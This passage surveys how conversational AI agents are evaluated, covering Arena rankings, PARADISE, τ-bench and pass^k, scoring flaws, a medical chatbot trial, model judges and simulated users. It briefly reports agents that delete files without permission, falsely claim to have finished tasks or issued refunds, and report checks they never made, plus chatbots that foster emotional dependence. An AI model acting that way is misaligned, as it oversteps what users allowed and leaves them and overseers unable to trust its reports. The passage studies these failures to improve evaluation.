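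Some of Arena's customers therefore have a strong interest in where they rank. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a piece of investor research, argues that Arena has a reason to stay neutral because its paid service relies on the same voters and reputation as the public ranking. Even a suspicion that customers get better treatment would make both the service and the ranking less valuable.

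This argument is reasonable for crude cheating, such as altering votes, which a whistleblower could expose, but it is weaker for small favours that outsiders can't see. Arena could test more private versions of a customer's models or show those models more often, and every vote would still be genuine. Arena could answer the suspicion by publishing, beside each score, how many versions the developer had tested and whether it was a customer. Many of Arena's critics, including Cohere and Surge AI, also have commercial interests, so readers have reason to look at the data on both sides.

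### Beyond the vote

A visitor who compares two agents' final answers may not notice how the agents reached them. Arena therefore has a separate ranking, Agent Arena, based on signals such as whether the agent completed the task, whether its tools worked and how well it followed the user's corrections. By 13 August 2026, this ranking covered 49 models and 1.79 million sessions in which people used agents for their own tasks. It also lists the cost per task, which was $1.78 for Claude Opus 5, then in first place, and $1.38 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in second. Arena changed the definitions of its signals on 18 November, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

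On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. IT之家 lists three behaviours the index covers: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing facts or statements to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Arena reports that newer models generally do better, but even the best sometimes delete files without permission or report checks they never made.

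A voter would probably miss a false claim of this kind, and might even prefer the answer because of it. The index is therefore a useful addition to the votes, but it compares models fairly only if they get similar tasks. If people trust one agent with their files and use another only to look things up, the first has far more chances to delete something.

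## Measuring whether the user's task gets done

When a user wants something definite done, an evaluator can check whether it happened, regardless of how well the conversation reads. An agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund may win a vote on Arena, but the shop's payment records will show that no money left the account. In Vinyals and Le's helpdesk session, testing the connection would have been better evidence than the actor's word that it worked.

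The evaluator first writes tasks, each with a starting situation, a goal for the user and an end state that a program can check. For a hotel's chatbot, one task might be to move a booking from Friday to Saturday if this costs no more than €20 extra. The evaluator sets up a copy of the hotel's database in which the change costs €15, and a real or simulated user pursues the goal in their own words. A program then checks whether the booking has moved. The evaluator also records how many turns and minutes each conversation took. Averages of these figures should include failed conversations, because otherwise a chatbot that gives up on hard requests will look fast.

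In some tasks the right outcome should be that nothing changes, for instance because moving the booking would cost €50. A chatbot that never does anything passes all of these tasks. The evaluator can run a do-nothing program on the whole set to find out how many points it scores.

### PARADISE: weighing success against cost

In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two spoken systems for Italian train times. System A asked the user to confirm each detail, while System B went on to the next question without confirming. System A succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell which difference mattered more.

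Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using the satisfaction of users to decide. They defined a system's performance as

$$\text{performance}=\alpha\,N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,N(c_i),$$

where κ measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost such as the number of turns, and α and the wᵢ are weights.

To calculate κ, the evaluator lists the facts that the user and the system have to exchange. For a train enquiry these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. If P(A) is the share of facts that came out right and P(E) is the share that would come out right by chance, then

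$$\kappa=\frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}.$$

Suppose a system gets 75% of answers right. If the answer is either morning or evening, and both are equally common, guessing would get 50% right and κ is 0.5. If the answer is one of four equally common cities, guessing would get 25% right and κ is 0.67. Because κ corrects for guessing, it can be used to compare systems that perform tasks of different difficulty.

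Success and costs come in different units, so the function N converts each into the number of standard deviations from its average over all the conversations. The evaluator then asks users how satisfied they were and uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict their answers.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for eight users of each system. The two costs were the total number of utterances and the number of "repair" utterances, which corrected misunderstandings. Of these, the regression kept only the number of repairs, partly because the two counts were closely related.

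| | Average κ | Average repairs | Average satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.83 | 27 | 2.0 |
| System B | 0.66 | 10 | 3.5 |

The fitted weights were 0.40 for κ and 0.78 for repairs. System A's κ is 0.24 standard deviations above the overall average and its repairs are 0.69 above, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. System B's is +0.44. System B scores higher despite its lower task success because its conversations had fewer repairs, although with so few users the difference isn't statistically significant.

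System B is better only if we accept satisfaction as the standard. System A exchanged every fact correctly with six of its eight users, and System B with only four. The invented users whose enquiries failed were all dissatisfied, but a real traveller who gets the wrong departure time may be satisfied until they reach the station. A railway might therefore set a minimum success rate and compare dialogue costs only among systems that reach it. Walker and colleagues also note that κ gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one, and warn against applying one task's weights to another. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, reports that PARADISE remained a common baseline, but that evaluators now use it much less because chatbots have become too complex for it.

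### From recorded conversations to a live database

PARADISE requires new conversations with users for every system. MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 typed conversations published in 2018, let researchers estimate success from existing conversations. In each one, one person looked for something such as a hotel or a train while another played the system. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the system being tested offers something that meets the user's requirements. The success rate is the share in which it also supplies all the details the user asked for, such as a phone number. Unlike BLEU, these rates give full credit for any suitable hotel, however the system words its offer.

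Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out that such tests are static, so the user can't object if the system offers the wrong hotel. In *τ-bench*, the team, from the customer-service agent company Sierra, instead had a language model play the customer. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database of a shop or an airline, but it doesn't see the customer's instructions.

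In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages, however it words the rest.

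This check is fair only if each task has a single right outcome. If the instructions don't mention how the customer wants to pay, for example, the simulated customer may choose differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, examined the ones with low success rates and rewrote any ambiguous instructions. They acknowledge that refining the tasks with one model may have introduced some bias.

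### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

GPT-4o, the best model in the first experiments, succeeded in 61% of attempts at the retail tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. To measure reliability, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

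$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=p^k.$$

If an agent completes a task 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.9%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 1.7%. A developer who records eight attempts and publishes the best transcript is in effect reporting pass@8. For someone who relies on the agent for the same request eight times, the relevant measure is pass^8.

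A high pass@k is useful when a program can pick out the successful attempt, for example by running tests on code, because the user never sees the failures. It is less useful for customer service, where an agent doesn't get several attempts at refunding the right order.

An evaluator who runs a task n times and sees c successes can estimate both measures by counting the possible groups of k attempts:

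$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose six of ten attempts at a task succeed and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 15 contain two successes, so pass^2 is 33%. Six pairs contain two failures and the other 39 contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 87%. The evaluator then averages each figure over all the tasks.

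GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. Its success rate was 61%, which would have given a pass^8 of about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it. The actual score was higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^8 and a pass@8 of 60%. Such an agent is much more useful to a company than one that fails at random, because the company can send the tasks the agent can't do to human staff.

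### Harder tests and higher scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has to act as well. The simulated customer can restart a simulated phone or turn off airplane mode, but needs the agent to explain what to do. A program combined small faults into 2,285 tasks and checked that each task's listed solution worked and that it failed if any steps were left out. The researchers used 114 of these tasks. A task counts as solved if, for example, the phone has service at the end. Agents succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled the phone themselves, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in communicating with the customer.

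In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent works for a bank and has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules and even some of its own tools. A customer who has lost a wallet may ask the agent to freeze a card when the bank's rules require cancelling it. GPT-5.2 did best, succeeding in 25.5% of attempts, and no system had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Even when the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best one reached only 39.7%. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that a program can grade 96 of the 97 tasks without a model judge.

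Like Walker and colleagues, Shi and colleagues also measured time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar success rates when they searched the documents by typing commands, but GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long. The success rate doesn't reflect this delay, which a customer waiting for a replacement card would notice.

Scores on all four sets of tasks have risen quickly. The table compares the best result when each set first appeared with the best 2026 result. The 2026 retail and airline results come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which ran 11 models on the English tasks. The other two come from *τ²-Bench Telecom* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

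| Tasks | First appeared | Best score then | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | June 2024 | 61% (GPT-4o) | 89% (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Airline | June 2024 | 35% (GPT-4o) | 87% (GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2) |
| Phone support | June 2025 | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% (JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2) |
| Banking | March 2026 | 26% (GPT-5.2) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The phone-support tasks are saturated, which means the best models score so close to 100% that the test can no longer separate them. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the phone-support tasks with the banking tasks in its combined index of model ability. A later version of the index, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, contains no tests from this family.

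The banking scores nearly doubled in under nine months, but better models may not account for all of the increase. In August Artificial Analysis adopted a new version of the test, which corrects grading errors in conversations where the agent recovers from a setback. The top three models scored 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%, a difference of less than one task out of 97 between first and third.

Agents have more trouble completing tasks by voice than by text. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes agents that mishear one letter of a customer's name, fail to identify the customer, and so can't do anything they ask. With background noise and interruptions, the voice agents it tested completed 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. By April 2026, the best voice agent had reached 67%, according to Sierra's *τ-voice*.

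### Faulty tasks and missing failures

A program that checks end states applies the same rule to every system, but the rule can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in half of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, including ones Amazon researchers had identified. But when Yano and colleagues adapted the test for Japanese, they still judged about 10% of the retail and airline tasks invalid. In some of these, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't specify which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to choose the one in the answer key.

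Faulty tasks lower the scores of good agents most. On the six airline tasks that Yano and colleagues repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8% in the faulty English version to 77.8% in the repaired Japanese one. These figures are rough, since they come from three attempts at each of six tasks. But the change in language can't explain the rise, because the same model did worse in Japanese (85.4%) than in English (95.1%) on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair. A company that serves Japanese customers would therefore learn too little from the English score.

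Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring that, in effect, selected which attempts counted. When an agent returned an empty message or a garbled command, the test software treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times and then left the attempt out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with empty messages and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted such attempts as failures, its score was 28.7%.

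The software had dropped many of the bad conversations, even though nobody had picked out the good ones by hand. The flaw made little difference for the strongest models, which rarely return empty messages. It also doesn't explain the saturation of the phone-support tasks, since Qwen3.5-397B scored 98.5% on them with the flaw corrected. Evaluators can guard against this kind of error by publishing how many attempts they started as well as how many they scored.

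### When the user is a real person

In τ-bench, the agent itself changes the database. But a chatbot often only gives advice, and the outcome depends on what the person does with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 9 February 2026) tested this in a randomised trial run from the University of Oxford.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as having a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group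 used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right response |
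|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a model chose the right response no more often than the control group did, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts show that information got lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model named a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third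 of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

The scoring exaggerates this second loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, so they had fewer chances of a match than the models did. The scoring rule can't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one, because it applied to both groups.

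The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or read the advice more carefully. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, for which an ordinary web search works well. The exact figures may therefore not apply to today's assistants, but the trial shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. Scores on medical licensing exam questions were no better a guide. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

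The simulated patients would have misled an evaluator too, because they did better than real people and their success at naming conditions in each scenario had no detectable correlation with the human participants' success. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such chatbots with real users before public release.

### What an end state leaves out

An agent can reach the right end state while breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may pass even if it returns an item without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. When they removed the policy, GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. It could evidently complete most of those tasks by common sense, so passing them is little evidence that an agent follows its rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, removing the policy lowered its success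 rate by 22 points.

Evaluators can also check the conversation itself. In the shop example, a program or a reader could verify that the customer agreed before each change. Barres and colleagues' software can also check whether the agent took certain actions or gave certain information, although their phone-support tasks are scored only on the end state. Adding checks may fail an agent that completes the task in a legitimate way the evaluator hadn't thought of.

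Users may be satisfied even when the task has failed. If an agent promises a refund and never issues it, the customer may give it five stars and discover the problem weeks later. A chatbot's confidence can also persuade users. One participant in Bean and colleagues' trial explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Fitting PARADISE's weights to ratings collected right after the conversation would reward empty promises and a confident tone. It is safer to record satisfaction and task success separately, and to read the conversations in which the user was satisfied but the task failed, since complaints won't reveal them.

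Some goals are definite but hard to check. In *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026), a beginner asks why their program plays no sound. One chatbot gives a correct but abstract explanation of variable names. Another tells the beginner to find the line that creates the sound and compare the two names letter by letter. A test of the program could show whether the sound plays, but a chatbot could pass it by supplying the corrected code without teaching the beginner anything. Ding and Tan made up this example and don't measure how often such a test would mislead. A teacher could check whether the beginner has learned anything by setting a similar problem later, without the chatbot.

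Open-domain conversation usually has no task to check. Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) wrote in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* that evaluating chatbots properly without a signal such as task completion was an open problem. Someone who chats about their day for company leaves no booking or refund for a program to look up, so the evaluator needs a judgement of the conversation itself.

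## Language models as raters and as simulated users

People can judge conversations like these, but this is slow and expensive, especially when the conversations are long. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 online workers to talk to nine language models about either a maths problem or a document the worker was writing. The 909 conversations averaged more than 20 minutes and cost about $10,000 to collect, or $11 each. Having a language model play the user and rate the chatbot cost less than 3% as much.

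*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the American retailer Lowe's that rates about 50,000 records from its chatbots every day. Rating them by hand, at one minute each, would take about a hundred full-time raters.

Evaluators use language models as judges, which rate another system's conversations, and as simulated users, which play the human side of a test conversation. Either one can introduce errors, so an evaluator who uses both has to check each separately.

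### Setting up a model judge

The evaluator first writes a rubric that explains what to look for and what each score means. A language model, acting as the judge, receives the rubric and either scores one whole conversation or chooses between two. When the judge compares two conversations, the evaluator runs it twice with the conversations in opposite orders and records a tie if the verdict changes. Averaging the results from several developers' models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks.

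This method became popular with MT-Bench, which the team behind Chatbot Arena published in 2023. GPT-4 judged answers to MT-Bench's two-part questions and agreed with people in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models now score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so it can no longer separate them.

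The MT-Bench team also found that judges, like human raters, can favour one position, which is why each pair is judged in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't help with length bias, because the longer answer is still longer. To test for length bias, the team took answers that contained a list and padded them with a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rated the padded answer higher about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time.

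A judge may also favour models from its own family, perhaps because their style is familiar. This bias is hard to measure because those models' answers may actually be better. An evaluator has to check whether the judge scores those answers higher than other judges do, after allowing for how lenient each judge is in general.

### Criteria for each conversation

Asking for a rating of a reply from 1 to 10 leaves the criteria largely up to the judge. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations published in 2025, uses many narrower questions instead. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply tells the user to call an ambulance, and assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A model judge decides only whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

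Suppose the positive criteria for a conversation are worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a reply meets the first and third but makes a mistake worth −5. It scores (10 + 4 − 5)/20, or 45%. Physicians made the medical decisions in advance, so the judge needs less medical knowledge. But the judge can't penalise a mistake that no criterion covers, and longer replies have more chances to meet the positive criteria.

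HealthBench also reports the expected score of the worst of k replies to the same conversation. If an evaluator has n replies with scores from $s_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $s_{(n)}$, the highest, the formula is

$$\text{worst-of-}k=\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1}\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_{(i)}.$$

Four replies that score 30, 60, 70 and 80 have an average of 60. Of the six possible pairs, three have 30 as their lower score, two have 60 and one has 70, so the worst of two averages 46.7.

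The worst of several scores, like the best, partly reflects random error. Here the error is the judge's, and the evaluator can reduce it by having several judges score each reply.

Partial credit can also hide a serious mistake. In one of Ye and colleagues' test conversations, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for easy flowers to grow at home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a reply that recommends them scores zero, however good the rest is. The best model, GPT-5.5, earned 77.2% of the available credit across all tasks but met every criterion in only 41.1% of replies.

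### Checking the judge against people

An evaluator can validate a judge the same way as a log scanner, by comparing its labels with people's labels on a random sample. At least two people should label each conversation so the evaluator can also see how much people agree.

*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) ran a check of this kind on voice agents in group discussions. Three people and GPT-5 judged whether each of 280 replies fitted the discussion. Krippendorff's alpha among the people was 0.745, and kappa between GPT-5 and their majority verdict was 0.646. A majority verdict contains fewer careless mistakes than one person's, so a judge as reliable as a person should agree with it more closely than people agree with one another. GPT-5's agreement was lower, so it seems to have been useful but somewhat less reliable than a person. The sample had only 20 replies from each of 14 test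 settings, too few to show whether GPT-5 favoured some systems over others.

Favouring one system matters more than overall accuracy when an evaluator compares chatbots. Let p be the true share of good replies, a the share of good replies that the judge passes, and b the share of bad ones that it passes. The judge will report

$$p_{\text{judge}}=a\,p+b\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{p_{\text{judge}}-b}{a-b}.$$

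Suppose that 70% of chatbot A's replies are good, and that the judge passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. The judge will pass 72% of A's replies overall. If chatbot B is equally good but its bad replies sound more convincing, so that the judge passes half of them, B will score 78%. An evaluator can correct for this difference by estimating, separately for each chatbot, how often the judge passes good replies and how often it passes bad ones.

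For the system at Lowe's, four people labelled a large validation sample of 12,980 records, but only one person labelled each record, so nobody can calculate how often the labellers would have agreed. The evaluation model's main result, an F1 score of 0.93 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect), is for sorting requests by topic. That result doesn't show whether the model's scores for helpfulness and truthfulness match people's opinions.

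A judge can also be lenient about one quality and strict about another. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of a customer-service agent and then rated it in a survey. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. It scored the agent as more humanlike than the participants did, by 55% of the scale's length, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Subtracting the same amount from all of GPT-5.1's ratings would therefore make some of them less accurate.

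### When judges agree with one another

Many studies report how much several model judges agree with each other, which is cheaper than asking people. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro to judge 22 model configurations. Over 77,481 decisions, each on one criterion, the judges had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.835. Pairs of judges agreed 94.1% of the time, compared with about 64% expected by chance.

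The judges ranked the 22 configurations in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.98, but their scores differed. Qwen was 3 to 4 points more lenient, and the judges' scores for Claude Opus 4.6 were up to 8.7 points apart. The top seven configurations span only 6.4 points, so comparing scores from different judges could easily put two models in the wrong order. Ye and colleagues found no significant bias towards models from a judge's own family, with an estimated advantage of 0.4 points.

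These figures show that the criteria are clear enough for different models to apply in the same way, but not that the judges are right. Suppose 20 of 100 replies contain an invented fact, and three judges all miss the same 15 because the facts sound plausible. The judges agree perfectly, yet miss three quarters of the errors. Models trained on much the same text may well miss the same errors in this way.

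An evaluator can look for such blind spots by planting errors in perfect answers and counting how many the model judge catches. Ye and colleagues made deliberate changes to perfect answers to test an ordinary program, which they used instead of a model judge for one type of task.

In some studies, the conclusion depends on which judge is used even though the judges' rankings agree. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model played the users, such as a recently widowed man, and in most conversations the user became increasingly attached to or dependent on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 scored every reply for seven kinds of behaviour, from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages attachment).

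The two judges' average scores for whole conversations had a rank correlation of 0.80. They agreed less on single replies, with correlations below 0.6 for five of the six main behaviours. As with other measures, a judge good enough to rank chatbots may be too unreliable to pick out individual bad replies.

The judges also used the scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies, and GPT-5.2 to 8.9%. The judges disagreed in ten of 24 planned comparisons between conversations with and without emotional pressure about whether the pressure had significantly raised a chatbot's score. In seven of those ten, they also disagreed about the direction of the effect. For example, according to Claude Sonnet 4's scores, pressure made both Claude chatbots more willing to accept human descriptions of themselves, but according to GPT-5.2's, it made them less willing.

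The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, so the ranking is fairly safe. Claims about how much worse one chatbot is than another are not safe, because the size of the gap depended on the judge. The highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest in Claude Sonnet 4's scores and 2.4 times the lowest in GPT-5.2's.

### Why old test sets flatter judges

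A judge may look reliable because its test was easy. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) point out in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* that researchers often tested judges on replies from early neural networks and other weak chatbots. In one such test set, a person says they are chatting with clients on the internet and is asked what service they provide. The chatbot Mitsuku replies, "Is there only one?" Almost any judge would notice that this is worse than a sensible answer.

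Mendonça and colleagues then took 100 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written. Their three annotators found no grammatical errors in any of them, so the judges' near-perfect scores for fluency meant little. The judges were much worse at noticing contradictions and failures of common sense. GPT-4's scores for overall quality correlated with people's at only about 0.38. Newer judges may do better, but evaluators still have to test them on conversations as good as the ones they will judge.

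Correlation depends on how much the conversations differ as well as on the judge. If true quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ and the judge adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the correlation between its scores and true quality is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

A judge with an error of 1 point has a correlation of 0.89 on a mixture of good and terrible chatbots whose quality varies by 2 points, but only 0.45 on similar chatbots whose quality varies by half a point. Part of GPT-4's low correlation may therefore come from the sample, in which most conversations were good.

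The CoMPASS results show the same effect. The correlation was 0.80 across conversations with eight very different chatbots, but averaged only 0.47 within a single chatbot's conversations. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot.

### From self-chat to simulated customers

The cheapest way to simulate a user is self-chat, in which a chatbot writes both sides of the conversation. People or a model judge then rate the result. When Li and colleagues tried this with ACUTE-Eval, self-chats led to the same verdicts as chats with people for most systems, but not all. A chatbot talking to itself never meets a user who is confused, bored or much briefer than it is, so self-chat can miss faults that such users would reveal.

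Evaluators now usually simulate a user by giving a separate language model a goal and a description of the person to play, as in the customer-service test τ-bench. To test this method, Zhou and colleagues gave 165 τ-bench tasks to people and to 31 simulated users. Both groups worked with the same agent, GPT-5.2, so any difference in its results came from the users.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, in up to 77.8% of conversations. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. People often began with a general request such as "I need help with a return", while simulated users tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, so the agent had to ask for missing information less often.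 People were also more likely to complain or blame the agent, whereas simulated users often politely suggested another approach.

Unclear requests were harder to simulate. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, rarely expressed any. It also sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

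Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it more realistic. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, the simulated user, a new prompt based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from the agent's success rates with people.

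On one measure, though, some simulated users were almost as close to the human participants as other people were. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured how far apart the success rates were at each level. One group of people differed from another by 8.1 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6. Like the simulators, the participants were playing a part, and customers with a real problem might be more impatient or try harder to solve it.

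### The choice of simulator and of people

Changing the simulated user can change an agent's score as much as improving the agent would. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o acted as a shop's agent and succeeded in 67.0% of conversations when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as its user and 44.5% with GPT-5. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if both agents had the same simulated user.

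Seshadri and colleagues also had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, although one of these groups had only 22 participants. The differences between countries could have been due to chance.

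The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. That happened to match its success rate with speakers of Standard American English, but its rate with the other group was more than 10 points lower, a difference that can't be detected with a single simulated customer.

Seshadri and colleagues also concluded that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. Part of this pattern could be selection bias, because they sorted tasks by the results of five simulated conversations and then compared people's results with those same five. If the agent really succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five conversations. The task would then count as one of the hardest, and would tend to look easier in a new test, even one with the same simulated user. Running the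 simulations again after sorting the tasks would show how much of the pattern remains.

Conversations with people and with simulated users also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some participants may have overlooked part of their instructions, which real customers don't have. But real customers also misunderstand and forget things, and a developer who reads only simulated failures may spend too little time on helping them recover from these mistakes.

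### Simulated users that make mistakes

A simulated user can forget its goal, invent facts or end the conversation too soon. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), an ordinary simulator based on Qwen3 failed to complete 137 of 500 sets of instructions. Half of its errors involved straying from the goal, such as by skipping a step or doing steps out of order. The assistant it talked to chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so the assistant hardly ever caused the failures. A new method reduced the failures to 34.

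Other studies report far fewer mistakes. Shi and colleagues had two experts check 194 conversations from their banking test, and found serious errors by the simulated customer in four. They counted an error as serious if it could make even a perfect agent fail, as when the simulated customer invents the details a bank uses to verify identity. *AppWorld-UL* reports four wrong replies out of 312.

Simulators could still be too helpful despite these low rates, because revealing everything at once would never make a perfect agent fail. *ARGUS* (2026), which also counts violations that help the agent, reports that with ordinary simulators, 48% to 61% of the agent's successes came in conversations where the simulated user had broken its rules, for instance by giving away key information early or accepting whatever a struggling agent offered. The figure was 34% for the competing simulator that *ARGUS*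 introduces. Its authors had a reason to use a strict standard, since they were presenting an alternative. Even so, an evaluator who looks for simulator errors only in failed conversations will miss the ones that helped the agent.

Some evaluators discard a conversation and start again when the simulated user makes a mistake. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents that search medical records, the most common reason was that the simulated user left out a required detail. Starting again is fair only if the evaluator checks successful conversations for such mistakes as carefully as failed ones.

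### Sounding human and giving the right result

A simulated user can sound human and still lead to the wrong result. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. It measured how human the simulators' messages sounded and whether the agent succeeded and failed in the same cases as it did with people. The two measures ranked the simulators differently, so an evaluator should check both. A casual message such as "hey, need to return smth" is easy to imitate, but it is weak evidence of how the simulated user will act when the agent makes a mistake.

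Simulators seem better at ranking systems than at estimating how well each one works. *AutoSim* (2026) used a simulated user to compare conversational search systems. It ranked about 83% of pairs in the same order as NIST assessors in one year and about 95% in two others. But a simulator that relied on a prompt alone found a relevant passage in 57% of the cases where real users had found none. A team using a simulator might therefore choose correctly between two search systems but misjudge whether either is good enough to launch.

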